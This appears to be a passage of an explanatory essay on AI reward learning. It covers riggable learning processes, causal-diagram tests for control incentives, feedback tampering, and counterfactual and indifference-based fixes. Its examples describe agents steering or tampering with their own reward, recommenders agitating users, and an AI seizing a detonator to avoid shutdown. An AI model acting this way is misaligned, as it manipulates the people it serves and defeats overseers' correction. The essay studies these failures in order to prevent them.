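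The definition has to be this strict because, as *Why we want unbiased learning processes* points out, a sensible agent may choose a policy that is worse *on average* than an alternative under every reward function. Consider a decorator whose client is equally likely to want a room blue or yellow. The right colour is worth 1 point, the wrong colour −2, and leaving the room alone 0. If the decorator asks and then paints the room as requested, it will be blue half the time and yellow the other half. This policy would average −0.5 for someone who always wanted blue or someone who always wanted yellow, so both would prefer a decorator who did nothing. The policy is still a good one, because the actual client always gets the right colour. It doesn't count as sacrificing reward with certainty, because it sometimes scores 1 under either function.

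### Which learning processes allow it

Proposition 6 of the paper states that if a process is unriggable, a policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that the best policy does make such a sacrifice. Each candidate reward function is given a pass mark above anything the best policy could score and below anything the alternative could score. With the costly mother, the pass marks can be 9.5 for the banker's function and 0.5 for the doctor's. If the agent ends up with a mixture of the two functions, its pass mark is the same mixture of 9.5 and 0.5. The alternative always scores above its pass mark, while the supposedly best policy always scores below its own. In an unriggable process, both policies have the same expected reward function and therefore the same average pass mark. The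 alternative must then have the higher value, which contradicts the assumption that the other policy is the best.

The child example shows where the argument depends on unriggability. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, the average pass mark is 5 whomever the child asks. Asking the father is worth 5.5 and asking the mother 4.5, so the child asks its father and avoids the loss. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the pass mark is 9.5 for asking her and 0.5 for asking him. Asking her is then worth 9, which is half a point below the pass mark but still far more than the child would get by asking him and beating the lower mark.

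By the same proposition, if an agent that plans well takes an action that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function, a designer can conclude that its learning process is riggable. She has to know the candidates, though, because an agent with a single fixed reward function could behave the same way without giving up any reward.

The guarantee rules out only this one kind of bad behaviour. The chess agent that swaps its reward functions and then loses on purpose has an unriggable process, and it can't sacrifice reward with certainty, because one function rewards a win for white and the other a win for black, so no game can be better under both. For the same reason, an agent that could choose between those two functions would never make such a sacrifice, although its process would be riggable. The child whose parents disagree also has a riggable process but makes no such sacrifice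 if asking either parent carries no penalty. It picks its own career by choosing which parent to ask, and that choice loses no reward under either function.

Theorem 7 deals with these cases by allowing the reward functions to change. A *relabelling* keeps the learning process's table of probabilities but replaces the reward functions in it. For example, one might replace $R_B$ and $R_D$ throughout the child's table with functions that reward quite different things. The replacement must be *affine*, which means that it preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. According to the theorem, a process is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling, the policy with the highest value sacrifices reward with certainty.

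One direction follows from Proposition 6. Relabelling preserves averages, so an unriggable process stays unriggable however it is relabelled. Its best policy therefore makes no such sacrifice under any relabelling.

For the other direction, the proof constructs a relabelling that produces the sacrifice. If a process is riggable, there is some point at which two actions lead to different expected reward functions. Take the last such point, so that the agent can't rig anything afterwards. For the child, the two actions are asking the mother and asking the father. Now replace the reward functions as follows:

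| Action | New reward under $R_B$ | New reward under $R_D$ | Function the child learns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 1 | −1 | $R_B$ | 1 |
| Ask the father | 2 | 0 | $R_D$ | 0 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point under both functions, but the child asks its mother. In longer problems, the new functions give 0 points unless the agent reaches the chosen point and takes one of the two actions, so no other plan is worth more.

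The theorem guarantees only that *some* set of reward functions would produce this behaviour, not that every agent with a riggable process will behave this way. The set used in the proof is contrived, because its functions depend on a single choice and ignore everything else. The child, for example, rigs its career without sacrificing anything when it has its original reward functions and there is no penalty for asking. The theorem is mainly useful as a warning to a designer who has settled how the agent will learn but not yet what it might learn, because the table of probabilities alone can't rule out this behaviour.

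In practice, this may happen in less contrived cases. Steering usually takes some time, money or effort, and losing these tends to set the agent back whatever its goal is. The agent still has a reason to steer if it gains more than it loses. The strict definition will seldom apply, because real outcomes vary so much that the worst result of one policy will rarely beat the best result of another, but steering can be just as wasteful without that certainty.

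### The child in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated world four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money lies just north of the starting square and a stethoscope just south. The banker's function gives 10 points for reaching the money, the doctor's gives 1 point for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 points for every move. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

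Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent, and the first answer determines the agent's reward function. Unlike the child in the earlier examples, this agent can also go straight to the money or the stethoscope without asking anyone. If it does, it gives each reward function a probability of one half.

The researchers trained the agent by Q-learning, in which the agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation and corrects those estimates by trial and error. There were 36 situations, combining twelve squares with three states of belief (banker, doctor or undecided). They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results. Q-learning could go wrong if something the agent learned later changed the value of its earlier moves, but that doesn't happen here because the two functions differ only on the last move.

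For comparison, they trained a second agent with an uninfluenceable process, which learns what the mother would say if asked, regardless of where the agent goes. They stipulated that the mother is right, so "true reward" means reward under the function she would name.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true reward | Comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
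| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either career equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The researchers built the important causal facts into these tiny worlds. The agent didn't have to work out that a conversation could change its goals, or how to influence a person, because walking into a square was enough. The experiments therefore show what the best policy is once an agent has such facts, and that simple trial and error can find it. They are weak evidence about whether a system would discover the same opportunities in a more complicated setting.

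The standard agent asks the mother even when she is certain to say "banker". It walks two squares east to ask her, comes back, and then goes north, scoring 9.5. The comparison agent goes straight north and scores 9.9. The standard agent can predict her answer, but if it went north without asking, it would still be undecided when it reached the money and would score only 4.9.

The detour lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 points under both reward functions. Going straight to the money gives 9.9 under the banker's function and −0.1 under the doctor's, while asking the mother first gives 9.5 and −0.5. The agent therefore sacrifices reward with certainty under the original functions, without any relabelling. The harm is small here, since the agent still does what its mother wants. A system that behaved like this with real people might mostly seem tiresome, because it would keep asking them to confirm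 what it already knew they would say.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither of them. Asking its father and then collecting the stethoscope would earn it only 0.7. It instead stays undecided and takes the money, which it scores at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the one move). Since medicine is the right career, its true reward is −0.1. The policy with the highest true reward is to go south for the stethoscope, which earns 0.9.

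People do something similar when they are fairly sure a letter contains a bill and leave it unopened so they can carry on as if they didn't know.

The agent can do this because the probabilities it holds before asking don't match its own beliefs. Armstrong and colleagues describe even odds as the most obvious default for an agent that hasn't asked. Even odds would be reasonable if the agent had no idea what its parents thought, but this agent's prior makes it certain that both would say "doctor". To satisfy conservation of expected evidence, it should give the doctor's function a probability of 1 before it asks anyone. Taking the money would then score −0.1, and the agent would go straight to the stethoscope. This mismatch could easily arise in practice if designers set the starting probabilities by hand while the agent formed its own predictions of what people would say.

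A better default can't repair every case. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no starting probability matches both answers.

When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, and the standard agent gains nothing by pushing the result towards banking. It still chooses to ask the father, because asking him and returning takes two fewer moves than asking the mother. This gives it a score of 5.2 instead of 5.0.

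Half the time the parents agree, and the agent's true reward averages 5.2. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its average true reward is therefore 2.45, so it saves 0.2 points of walking but loses more than half of what the comparison agent earns. It would have done better to ask nobody and take the money straight away, which earns 9.9 when the mother favours banking and −0.1 when she doesn't, an average of 4.9. Asking the father does worse because his answer carries no information about what the mother wants and sometimes sends the agent to the less valuable object.

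This result depends heavily on assuming that the mother is right. If the father were right, the standard agent would truly earn 5.2, and the comparison agent would drop to 2.25. The refusal to ask doesn't depend on this assumption, since both parents want the same thing in the case where it occurs. The waste in the needless question doesn't depend on it either, because the detour loses 0.4 under either function.

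If the parents always agree, the standard agent's shortcut does no harm, and the comparison agent takes it too.

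## How to find the incentive in a causal diagram

To test whether a learning process is riggable, a designer needs a full table of learning probabilities and a prior over all possible environments. She will rarely have either for a system that deals with real people, but she is more likely to know roughly what affects what. For instance, she may be sure that the posts on a website can change its users' opinions without knowing by how much. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) showed how to use such knowledge to work out which things an agent could gain from learning about and which it could gain from changing. They use a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of causes and effects with special nodes for the agent's decision and its goal.

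### Drawing the diagram

Each node in the diagram is a variable. A *decision node*, usually a square, is a choice the agent makes. A *utility node*, usually a diamond, is a number the agent tries to maximize. Every other variable is a *structure node*, usually a circle. An arrow means that the variable at its tail can directly affect the variable at its head, except that arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides. People often draw those arrows dotted. The arrows may never form a loop.

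The main example in *Agent Incentives* is an algorithm that chooses a series of posts to show a user. Its designers reward it for clicks. They want it to match the posts to her interests, but not to make her clicks easier to predict by showing her polarising material.

To draw this, we start with the decision (which posts to show) and the utility (clicks). Then we add whatever else the clicks depend on, which here is the user's opinions while she is reading. These depend on the posts and on the opinions she arrived with. Finally, we add the information available to the algorithm when it selects the posts, which is a model of her original opinions.

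```
 original opinion --------------> influenced opinion
        |                           ^             |
        v                           |             v
 model of opinion - - - -> [posts to show] ---> <clicks>
```

Square brackets mark the decision and angle brackets the utility. The broken arrow shows what the algorithm knows.

The user's opinion appears twice in the diagram because the algorithm both learns about it and changes it. With a single node, arrows would run from the opinion to the decision and back, forming a loop. Such a diagram therefore needs separate nodes for the user's opinion before and after the algorithm's decision.

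### What the agent gains by knowing

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could score higher by knowing it before deciding. The test is to add an arrow from the variable to the decision and compare the best possible scores with and without the arrow. The influenced opinion has no value of information because it doesn't exist until the algorithm has chosen.

Information is only useful if it bears on the utility and the agent doesn't already have it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give a way to check this with a pencil. Mark the decision and everything the agent observes, except the variable in question. Put the pencil on a utility node that the decision can affect, and try to reach the variable by these rules:

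- The pencil may move against the arrows through unmarked nodes.
- At any unmarked node, it may turn and move with the arrows.
- If it reaches a marked node while moving with the arrows, it must turn and move against them again.

Knowing a variable may be useful if you can trace an unblocked path to it. In the recommender diagram, a path runs from clicks back to the user's influenced opinion and then to her original opinion, so the original opinion is worth knowing. From there the path runs forward to the model of her opinion, so the model is useful too. Now suppose the algorithm also received a chart made entirely from the model. The path to the chart would be blocked at the model, which the algorithm already knows, so the chart would add nothing.

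A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy makes the decision depend on it. This can happen when a path of arrows leads from the variable to the decision, even after deleting the arrows from observations that add no useful information. The original opinion has such a path to the decision through the model, so the algorithm may respond to an opinion that it can't see directly. Response incentives are often desirable. For example, a system should respond to its shutdown button, and an agent that learns values should respond to what people want.

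### What the agent gains by changing

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could score higher by setting it directly. The user's original opinion has value of control, because the algorithm would do better if she started with more convenient views. But the algorithm can't change an opinion she held before it showed her anything, so value of control is a poor guide to behaviour. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it can't bring that about.

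A *control incentive* (in full, an instrumental control incentive) also depends on what the agent can affect. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. If the choice made with the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has a control incentive on the variable.

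Formally, let $X$ be the variable, $U$ the agent's total utility and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ what the agent has observed. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would have taken had the agent chosen $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ for the utility if $X$ takes that value while the actual decision has all its other effects. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every best policy $\pi^*$, some alternative $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

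Checking this inequality takes numbers, but the diagram alone is enough to find where it could hold. Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* states that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a path of arrows

$$\text{decision} \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow \text{utility}.$$

The agent can have an incentive to change $X$ only if a path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Otherwise, either the agent can't change $X$ or changing it doesn't affect the score. To show that such a path is also enough to make an incentive possible, the proof constructs an example. Every variable on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the one before it, and everything else stays at 0. The best decision is then 1, which earns 1 point. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had after a decision of 0, the agent would earn nothing.

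In the recommender diagram, only the influenced opinion and the clicks are on such a path. The algorithm might, for example, stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. A designer could remove the path by rewarding something that the influenced opinion doesn't affect.

### Two posts and two moods

Here is a made-up example with numbers. The algorithm can show a political post, which always agitates the user, or an apolitical one, which leaves her calm. Her probability of clicking depends on both the post and her mood:

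| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Apolitical post | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The political post earns 0.6, because it agitates the user, and the apolitical post earns 0.4, so the political post is the best choice. To check for a control incentive, we keep that post but give the user the mood she would have had after the apolitical one. She is now calm, and the political post earns only 0.3. This differs from 0.6, so there is a control incentive on her mood.

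In this case, the agitation is also the reason for the choice. If posts could not affect her mood, she would stay calm and the algorithm would show her the apolitical post and get 0.4. Being able to agitate her adds 0.2.

But a control incentive doesn't always change the decision. Suppose a calm user would click on the political post with probability 0.45 instead of 0.3. There is still a control incentive, because 0.45 differs from 0.6, but the algorithm would choose the political post even if it could not affect her mood. Everitt, Fox and their co-authors mention an alternative test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that separates these two cases by checking whether the agent would act differently if its decision did not affect the variable.

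The agent may even lose from the change it causes. Suppose the political post earns 0.6 from a calm user and 0.5 from an agitated one, while the apolitical post still earns 0.4 from a calm user. The algorithm shows the political post and gets 0.5, although it would get 0.6 if she stayed calm. This also counts as a control incentive, since the definition only requires the two numbers to differ. The agent would gain by controlling her mood separately from the post, but it can't.

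### Inference and manipulation

The diagram's labels don't establish which behaviour is harmless, although they seem to correctly separate finding out about a person from manipulating her. The algorithm can learn her original opinion but not control it, and it can gain by controlling her influenced opinion.

An agent may learn about someone in order to manipulate her. Suppose the click rates are the same as before, but half of the users are easily provoked and the other half always stay calm. Showing everyone the political post earns the algorithm an average of 0.45, and showing everyone the apolitical post earns it 0.4. With information about which users are easily provoked, it can show the political post only to them and earn 0.5. This information is valuable only because the algorithm can agitate people. If everyone stayed calm, the apolitical post would be best for every user, and the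 information would be useless.

The criterion can also flag an honest question. Asking a person what she wants affects her answer, which affects what the agent does next and therefore its reward. The diagram therefore has a path from the decision through the answer to the utility, as it would if the agent forged the answer.

These cases differ in where the path goes after the answer. Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish control for information from direct control. Their example is a system that recommends how many calories someone should eat, based on a step counter. Better software for the counter would raise the system's score only by improving its recommendations, whereas more exercise would improve the person's fitness whatever the system recommended. Everitt and Hutter apply the same idea to agents that act many times. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the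 agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. A question meets this condition if the answer only guides the agent, but not if it also determines what counts as reward.

A system may have a reason to interfere even if its designers reward it only for being right. The 2019 paper considers a question-answering system rewarded for correct answers. Suppose someone asks it whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. If investors trust the system, predicting bankruptcy could cause the company to fail. The diagram has a path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward. The diagram for a system rewarded for predicting people's choices would have a similar path if people saw the predictions before choosing.

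### Feedback tampering as a diagram

Everitt and Hutter draw learning from feedback with one node for the reward function the user intends and another for the one that currently determines the agent's reward. Simplified to a single turn, their diagram looks like this:

```
 intended reward function -----> learned reward function ----> <reward>

^                     ^

|                     |

[action] -------> state of the world
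```

The agent can raise its reward along two paths:

$$\text{action} \to \text{state of the world} \to \text{reward}$$
$$\text{action} \to \text{learned reward function} \to \text{reward}$$

The designers hope the agent will use the path through the state of the world, since that state is what the user cares about. Feedback tampering can take place along the path through the learned reward function.

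Everitt and Hutter illustrate this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that gives +1 for each rock and penalises diamonds. If it walks past the user, she corrects both values. It can also avoid her, or stand on squares that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The best policy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set both values to +1 and then collect everything.

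Both the user's correction and the agent's own switching use the arrow from the action to the learned reward function, so the diagram shows where tampering could happen but not which actions count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter have to separately specify the conditions under which the user expects the learned reward function to match the intended one. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent neither walks around the user nor steps on the special squares. Everitt and Hutter also note that nobody could identify tampering from an ordinary description of this grid, because the special squares only matter once someone has labelled them as part of the reward function.

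In the diagram of an uninfluenceable process, the reward instead depends directly on the intended reward function, which the agent can't affect, and the feedback is only evidence about that function. If the feedback doesn't affect the world or the reward, and isn't also a source of information about how the world works, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. That incentive can still be worrying, because an agent could get more information by forcefully interrogating the user, as Everitt and Hutter point out.

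### What each test detects

The riggability test and the test for a control incentive can give different results for the same agent. In the example of the child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, the child's choice of parent affects the answer, the answer determines the learned reward function, and that function determines the reward. The table shows the results of both tests for the learned reward function in this example and in the chess example, assuming that asking either parent carries no penalty.

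| Case | Riggability test | Path through the learned reward function | Control incentive with these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents always agree | Uninfluenceable | No | No |
| Parents answer independently, each career equally likely; banking earns 10, medicine 1 | Unriggable | Yes | No |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor"; banking earns 10, medicine 1 | Riggable | Yes | Yes |
| Same parents, but both careers earn 5 | Riggable | Yes | No |
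| Chess agent that can swap its reward functions | Unriggable | Yes | Yes |

When the parents answer independently, the child expects 5.5 points from asking either of them. Replacing one parent's answer with the other's doesn't change that average, so there is no control incentive. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks its mother and earns 10 points. It would earn 1 point if the father's answer replaced hers, so there is a control incentive.

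If both careers earn 5 points, the child can still choose its own goal, so the process is still riggable. But the child has no control incentive, because that depends on the score, and the child gains nothing by choosing.

The chess agent swaps its reward functions so that it can earn its point by losing on purpose. If the swap didn't affect its reward function, it would have to win, and would expect less than a full point. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the learned reward function, although it can't change that function on average.

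The two cases with a path but no incentive depend on an exact balance, either between the parents' probabilities or between the rewards. If that balance is slightly off, the incentive appears. Everitt et al. (2019) cite a result that almost all probabilities one could assign to a causal graph produce the dependencies the graph allows, and they expect something similar to hold for incentives. A path is therefore a good reason to suspect an incentive, though the incentive may be tiny.

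A designer can also draw a causal path that doesn't exist. If she draws the parents who always agree as two people with separate opinions, the child's choice seems to affect the answer. She can leave that arrow out by drawing their shared opinion as a single cause. To draw the diagram correctly, she has to understand how the household works.

One advantage of the control incentive is that a designer can check for it on any variable, including the person. The agent that only wants its teacher to smile passes the riggability test, but the path from its actions through her mood to its reward shows a possible control incentive. The recommender that maximises clicks also passes, because its reward function is fixed, yet it has an incentive to change what the user thinks.

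### Incentives the diagram can miss

A diagram can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. Agitating a user might be worth 0.2 extra clicks or 0.0002, and the diagram would have the same arrows either way. The theorems also describe the best possible policy, which a weak system may never find.

The results depend on how accurate the graph is. Everitt and colleagues note that many arrows follow from the system's design, since its designers decide what it observes and what they reward. The arrows that matter most for manipulation are less certain because they concern how people react.

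Ordinary usage data may not show which of these arrows belong in the diagram. In the two-post example, the political post always agitates the user, so the website records only two of the four click rates in the table, 0.6 for political posts and 0.4 for apolitical ones. An analyst could explain the data equally well by assuming that mood has no effect on clicks and that people like political posts more. She would then leave out the arrow from mood to clicks, and the control incentive would disappear from her diagram. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* makes the same point with two diagrams that predict identical results under every policy, although only one shows the incentive. To find out which is right, someone would have to change the user's mood separately from the post.

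*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates part of drawing the diagram. Its procedure starts from a causal graph, finds the variables that contribute some value of their own, and gives each one a value node with arrows from that variable and from its direct effects. This could help a designer who is unsure where to put the utility, but she still has to supply the causal graph.

The criterion also assumes a single decision, whereas most agents act many times. One option is to analyse each action separately. *MONA* (2025) does this for a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, in which the agent maximises only the reward for its current step, including an overseer's approval. At each step, an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on the resulting state and reward and on all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has a control incentive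 only on the immediate state and the rewards for that step, so it has no reason to influence a person now to get better ratings from her later. But because those rewards include the current approval, it could still gain by making this step look better than it is.

Analysing one decision at a time can go wrong when other parts of the system adapt. Everitt, Fox and their co-authors give the example of an actor-critic system, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which doesn't depend on the action's effects on the world. No path runs from the action through the state of the world to the actor's utility, so by the criterion there is no control incentive on the state. But in practice the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic learns to predict the actual reward and scores actions accordingly.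 Something similar could plausibly happen when developers train a language model on a second model's scores and keep updating the second model with people's ratings.

A system can change people without having an incentive to do so. *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Gorman, critiques the recommender diagram. A commenter on the paper pointed out that if every available post changes the user's opinion, the algorithm will change that opinion whichever post it chooses. One of the researchers behind the concept of a control incentive agreed that the lack of one doesn't make a variable safe from influence. He and his colleagues had added the word "instrumental" to the name to distinguish using a variable as a means from affecting it as a side effect.

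Armstrong and Gorman think the danger goes beyond side effects. If two variables carry much of the same information, an agent with a reason to control one may behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the other. Carey and colleagues had similarly warned about variables that act as proxies for each other. For example, an algorithm might have no incentive to change a user's political opinions but a strong incentive to change which news sites she visits. Most changes to her reading habits would probably affect her politics too.

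In 2025, Carey and his colleagues rewrote their paper and added *impact incentives*, which cover variables that an agent affects "intentionally or otherwise". A broader approach is to compare what happens to a person with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

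## Changing what the agent learns from

A designer can build this comparison into the learning itself. The agent then pursues the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed *default policy*, regardless of what it actually does. Armstrong and colleagues show that this can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but people's actual answers then carry less weight.

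### The third envelope

An agent can forge the note that is due in its envelope in an hour, but not one written an hour ago. Armstrong and colleagues add a third instruction, which is to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what its owner would have written.

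To turn this into a formula, start with any learning process $\rho$ and choose a default policy $\pi_0$. For each possible environment $\mu$, work out which histories the default would lead to and what $\rho$ would learn from them:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it weights these probabilities by its beliefs:

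$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho_{\pi_0}) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

This is the form that defines an uninfluenceable process. The first formula contains the default policy but not the agent's own, so the agent's actions cannot change which reward function goes with its environment.

If the default for the child choosing a career is "ask the mother", the right career is whatever the mother would say, even if the child asks its father. Suppose the parents would both say "banker" with probability 0.4, both say "doctor" with probability 0.4, and disagree in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.1. If the father says "banker", the mother would have said it too with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so his answer is evidence about hers. The comparison agent in the grid world worked this way. Its default was to walk east until it reached the mother and then the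 wall.

The method also fixes the chess agent, which passes the riggability test but swaps its reward functions so that it can lose on purpose. If the default is to do nothing, the swap doesn't change which outcome the agent should be rewarded for. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and is rewarded for white winning.

The default behavior need not be sensible. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. It loses 1 point for asking to see someone's ID, and 1 point if a human spot check, which happens 1% of the time, shows that it made the wrong decision about a wristband. At the bar it earns 1 point for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without. Half the guests are adults, and two-thirds of guests look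 their age. The robot expects about 0.5 points per guest if it judges by looks and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband.

Armstrong and O'Rourke take "always ask for ID" as the default and reward the robot according to whether the guest *would* have got a wristband under that policy. Only adults would have, so the robot no longer has a reason to rig the wristbands. Always asking would average −1 point, but the robot never has to do it. It goes by looks instead, and because it is no better at telling people's ages than before, it still serves about a third of the minors.

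### What the default decides

The choice of default can determine the answer before the agent asks anyone. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a default of asking the mother makes banking the right career, and a default of asking the father makes it medicine. If the default is to toss a coin to choose which parent to ask, each career keeps a probability of one half however much the agent asks.

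The seemingly neutral default of leaving the agent switched off works only if people would have stated their wishes anyway. A child whose default is to ask nobody, for example, would stay undecided forever. A default of finding out as much as possible could count answers that the agent would have got by badgering people. When people haven't yet thought a matter through, their views may also depend on whom they talk to first, so the choice of default can affect which views the agent learns.

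The agent must also infer answers that nobody gave. An hour after somebody turns it on, the world without it is easy to imagine. But after it has spent ten years answering a woman's letters and advising her about her job, it must largely guess what she would have wanted without it. She can't be sure either, because she never lived those years without it.

Everitt and Hutter think an agent can learn to make such estimates if people set its reward function in a stable way that is the same in the real and imagined worlds. In their grid world of rocks and diamonds, the default is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that she would have made diamonds valuable, so it collects diamonds.

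They compare this with *direct learning*, in which the agent treats feedback as evidence about the reward function the user intends. In an earlier version of their work, they called the two designs counterfactual and uninfluenceable reward modelling, but Armstrong and colleagues count both as uninfluenceable. Direct learning needs no default. But the designer has to specify how probable each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants, and the agent can't check this against experience because it never observes what the user wants. Designers usually assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, which doesn't describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. Counterfactual learning avoids the problem because an agent can observe what people write in envelopes. Both designs can take a lot of computation.

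Counterfactual learning can also hold people to views they have since abandoned. Suppose a couple would have written "plant oleander along the fence", but the agent tells them that oleander could poison their dog, and they ask for lavender instead. The agent still plants oleander, because that is what they would have asked for if it had stayed off. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent may ignore a real change of mind if it would not have happened under the default. The designer could choose a default that includes telling people relevant facts, which would help the couple, but she would have to decide beforehand which ways of informing people are fair.

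She would also have to define her terms. If the process is "ask a parent", the agent needs to know what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and his co-authors connect this with the *symbol grounding problem*, the difficulty of tying a symbol inside a machine to the thing it stands for. They don't solve it. A loose definition would make manipulation possible again, since a child that could count anyone as a parent could choose its own answer.

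### A correction after each action

In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues describe an algebraic repair that works with averages instead of asking what a particular person would have said. After each action, the designer adds a correction to whatever reward function the original process learns. She chooses it so that the action leaves the expected reward function unchanged:

$$T(h_m a) = e(h_m) - \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o).$$

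Here $e(h_m)$ is the corrected expectation before the action. The sum is the original process's expectation after the action, assuming the agent follows the default from then on. The corrected process starts from the default's expected reward function, and each correction cancels any drift away from it.

Their example has two actions, which we can set in a kitchen. A robot may start cooking at once, in which case it learns that it should bake bread. Or it may ask first, in which case its owner is equally likely to say "bread" or "soup". The default is to start at once, so the expected reward function is $R_{bread}$. Asking would change it to $\tfrac12 R_{bread} + \tfrac12 R_{soup}$. The correction for asking is therefore

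$$T = R_{bread} - \left(\tfrac12 R_{bread} + \tfrac12 R_{soup}\right) = \tfrac12 R_{bread} - \tfrac12 R_{soup}.$$

| What happens | Original reward function | Corrected reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Robot starts at once | $R_{bread}$ | $R_{bread}$ |
| Robot asks, owner says "bread" | $R_{bread}$ | $\tfrac32 R_{bread} - \tfrac12 R_{soup}$ |
| Robot asks, owner says "soup" | $R_{soup}$ | $\tfrac12 R_{bread} + \tfrac12 R_{soup}$ |

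The last two rows average to $R_{bread}$, so the process is now unriggable. But the robot no longer does what its owner asks. If she says "soup", it values bread and soup equally. If she says "bread", it counts soup as a loss, so it might gain by pouring away soup that somebody else made. The correction has created a goal that nobody proposed, since the original process could only have led to bread, soup or a mixture of the two.

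A different default would help here. If the default is to ask, the robot follows its owner's answer when it asks, and values both dishes equally if it starts without asking. But changing the default doesn't always work. Suppose the child thinks its mother will say "banker" with probability 0.9 and its father with probability 0.5. If the default is to ask the mother and the child asks its father instead, the answer "banker" makes its reward function $1.4R_B - 0.4R_D$. If the default is to ask the father and the child asks its mother, the answer "doctor" makes it $1.4R_D - 0.4R_B$. With either default, one possible answer makes the child want to do badly at the other career.

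The correction does not prevent the chess agent's swap, because the swap leaves the average reward function unchanged. The correction also depends on the agent's predictions. If the robot is wrong about how often its owner says "soup", the correction will be the wrong size.

### Paying the agent for the change

In 2015, Armstrong had already stated a strict form of the riggability test, called "conservation of expected ethics", which must hold even given some further fact. He was not sure how to build an agent that meets it, so he turned to a rougher method that leaves the learning process unchanged but removes the agent's incentive to interfere with it.

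The idea came from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which gives the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person first, unless it were indifferent to the explosion and so had no reason to.

The 2015 version applies this to changes of goal. An agent is maximising a reward function $u$ when it receives a signal to switch to $v$. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a minute chance of blocking it permanently. If it gets through, the agent's new goal is

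$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u),$$

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The arrow $u \to v$ means that the signal got through, and $u \to u$ means that the device blocked it. The agent gives up what it expects to earn from its new goal and receives what it would have expected from keeping the old one.

Suppose a robot expects 10 points from collecting rocks. If its user switches it to diamonds, it will expect 4, so it receives 6 extra points. If she switches it to shells, it will expect 8, so it receives 2 extra points. It expects 10 points in every case, so it gains nothing by influencing her choice. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues its old goal fully until the switch and its new goal fully afterwards.

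Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same idea to the concert robot. At the door it tries only to get the wristbands right, and at the bar it serves whoever is wearing one. If a human has corrected a wristband, the correction counts. This is an important advantage over the counterfactual method, which they consider useless when people want to control the agent in the actual world.

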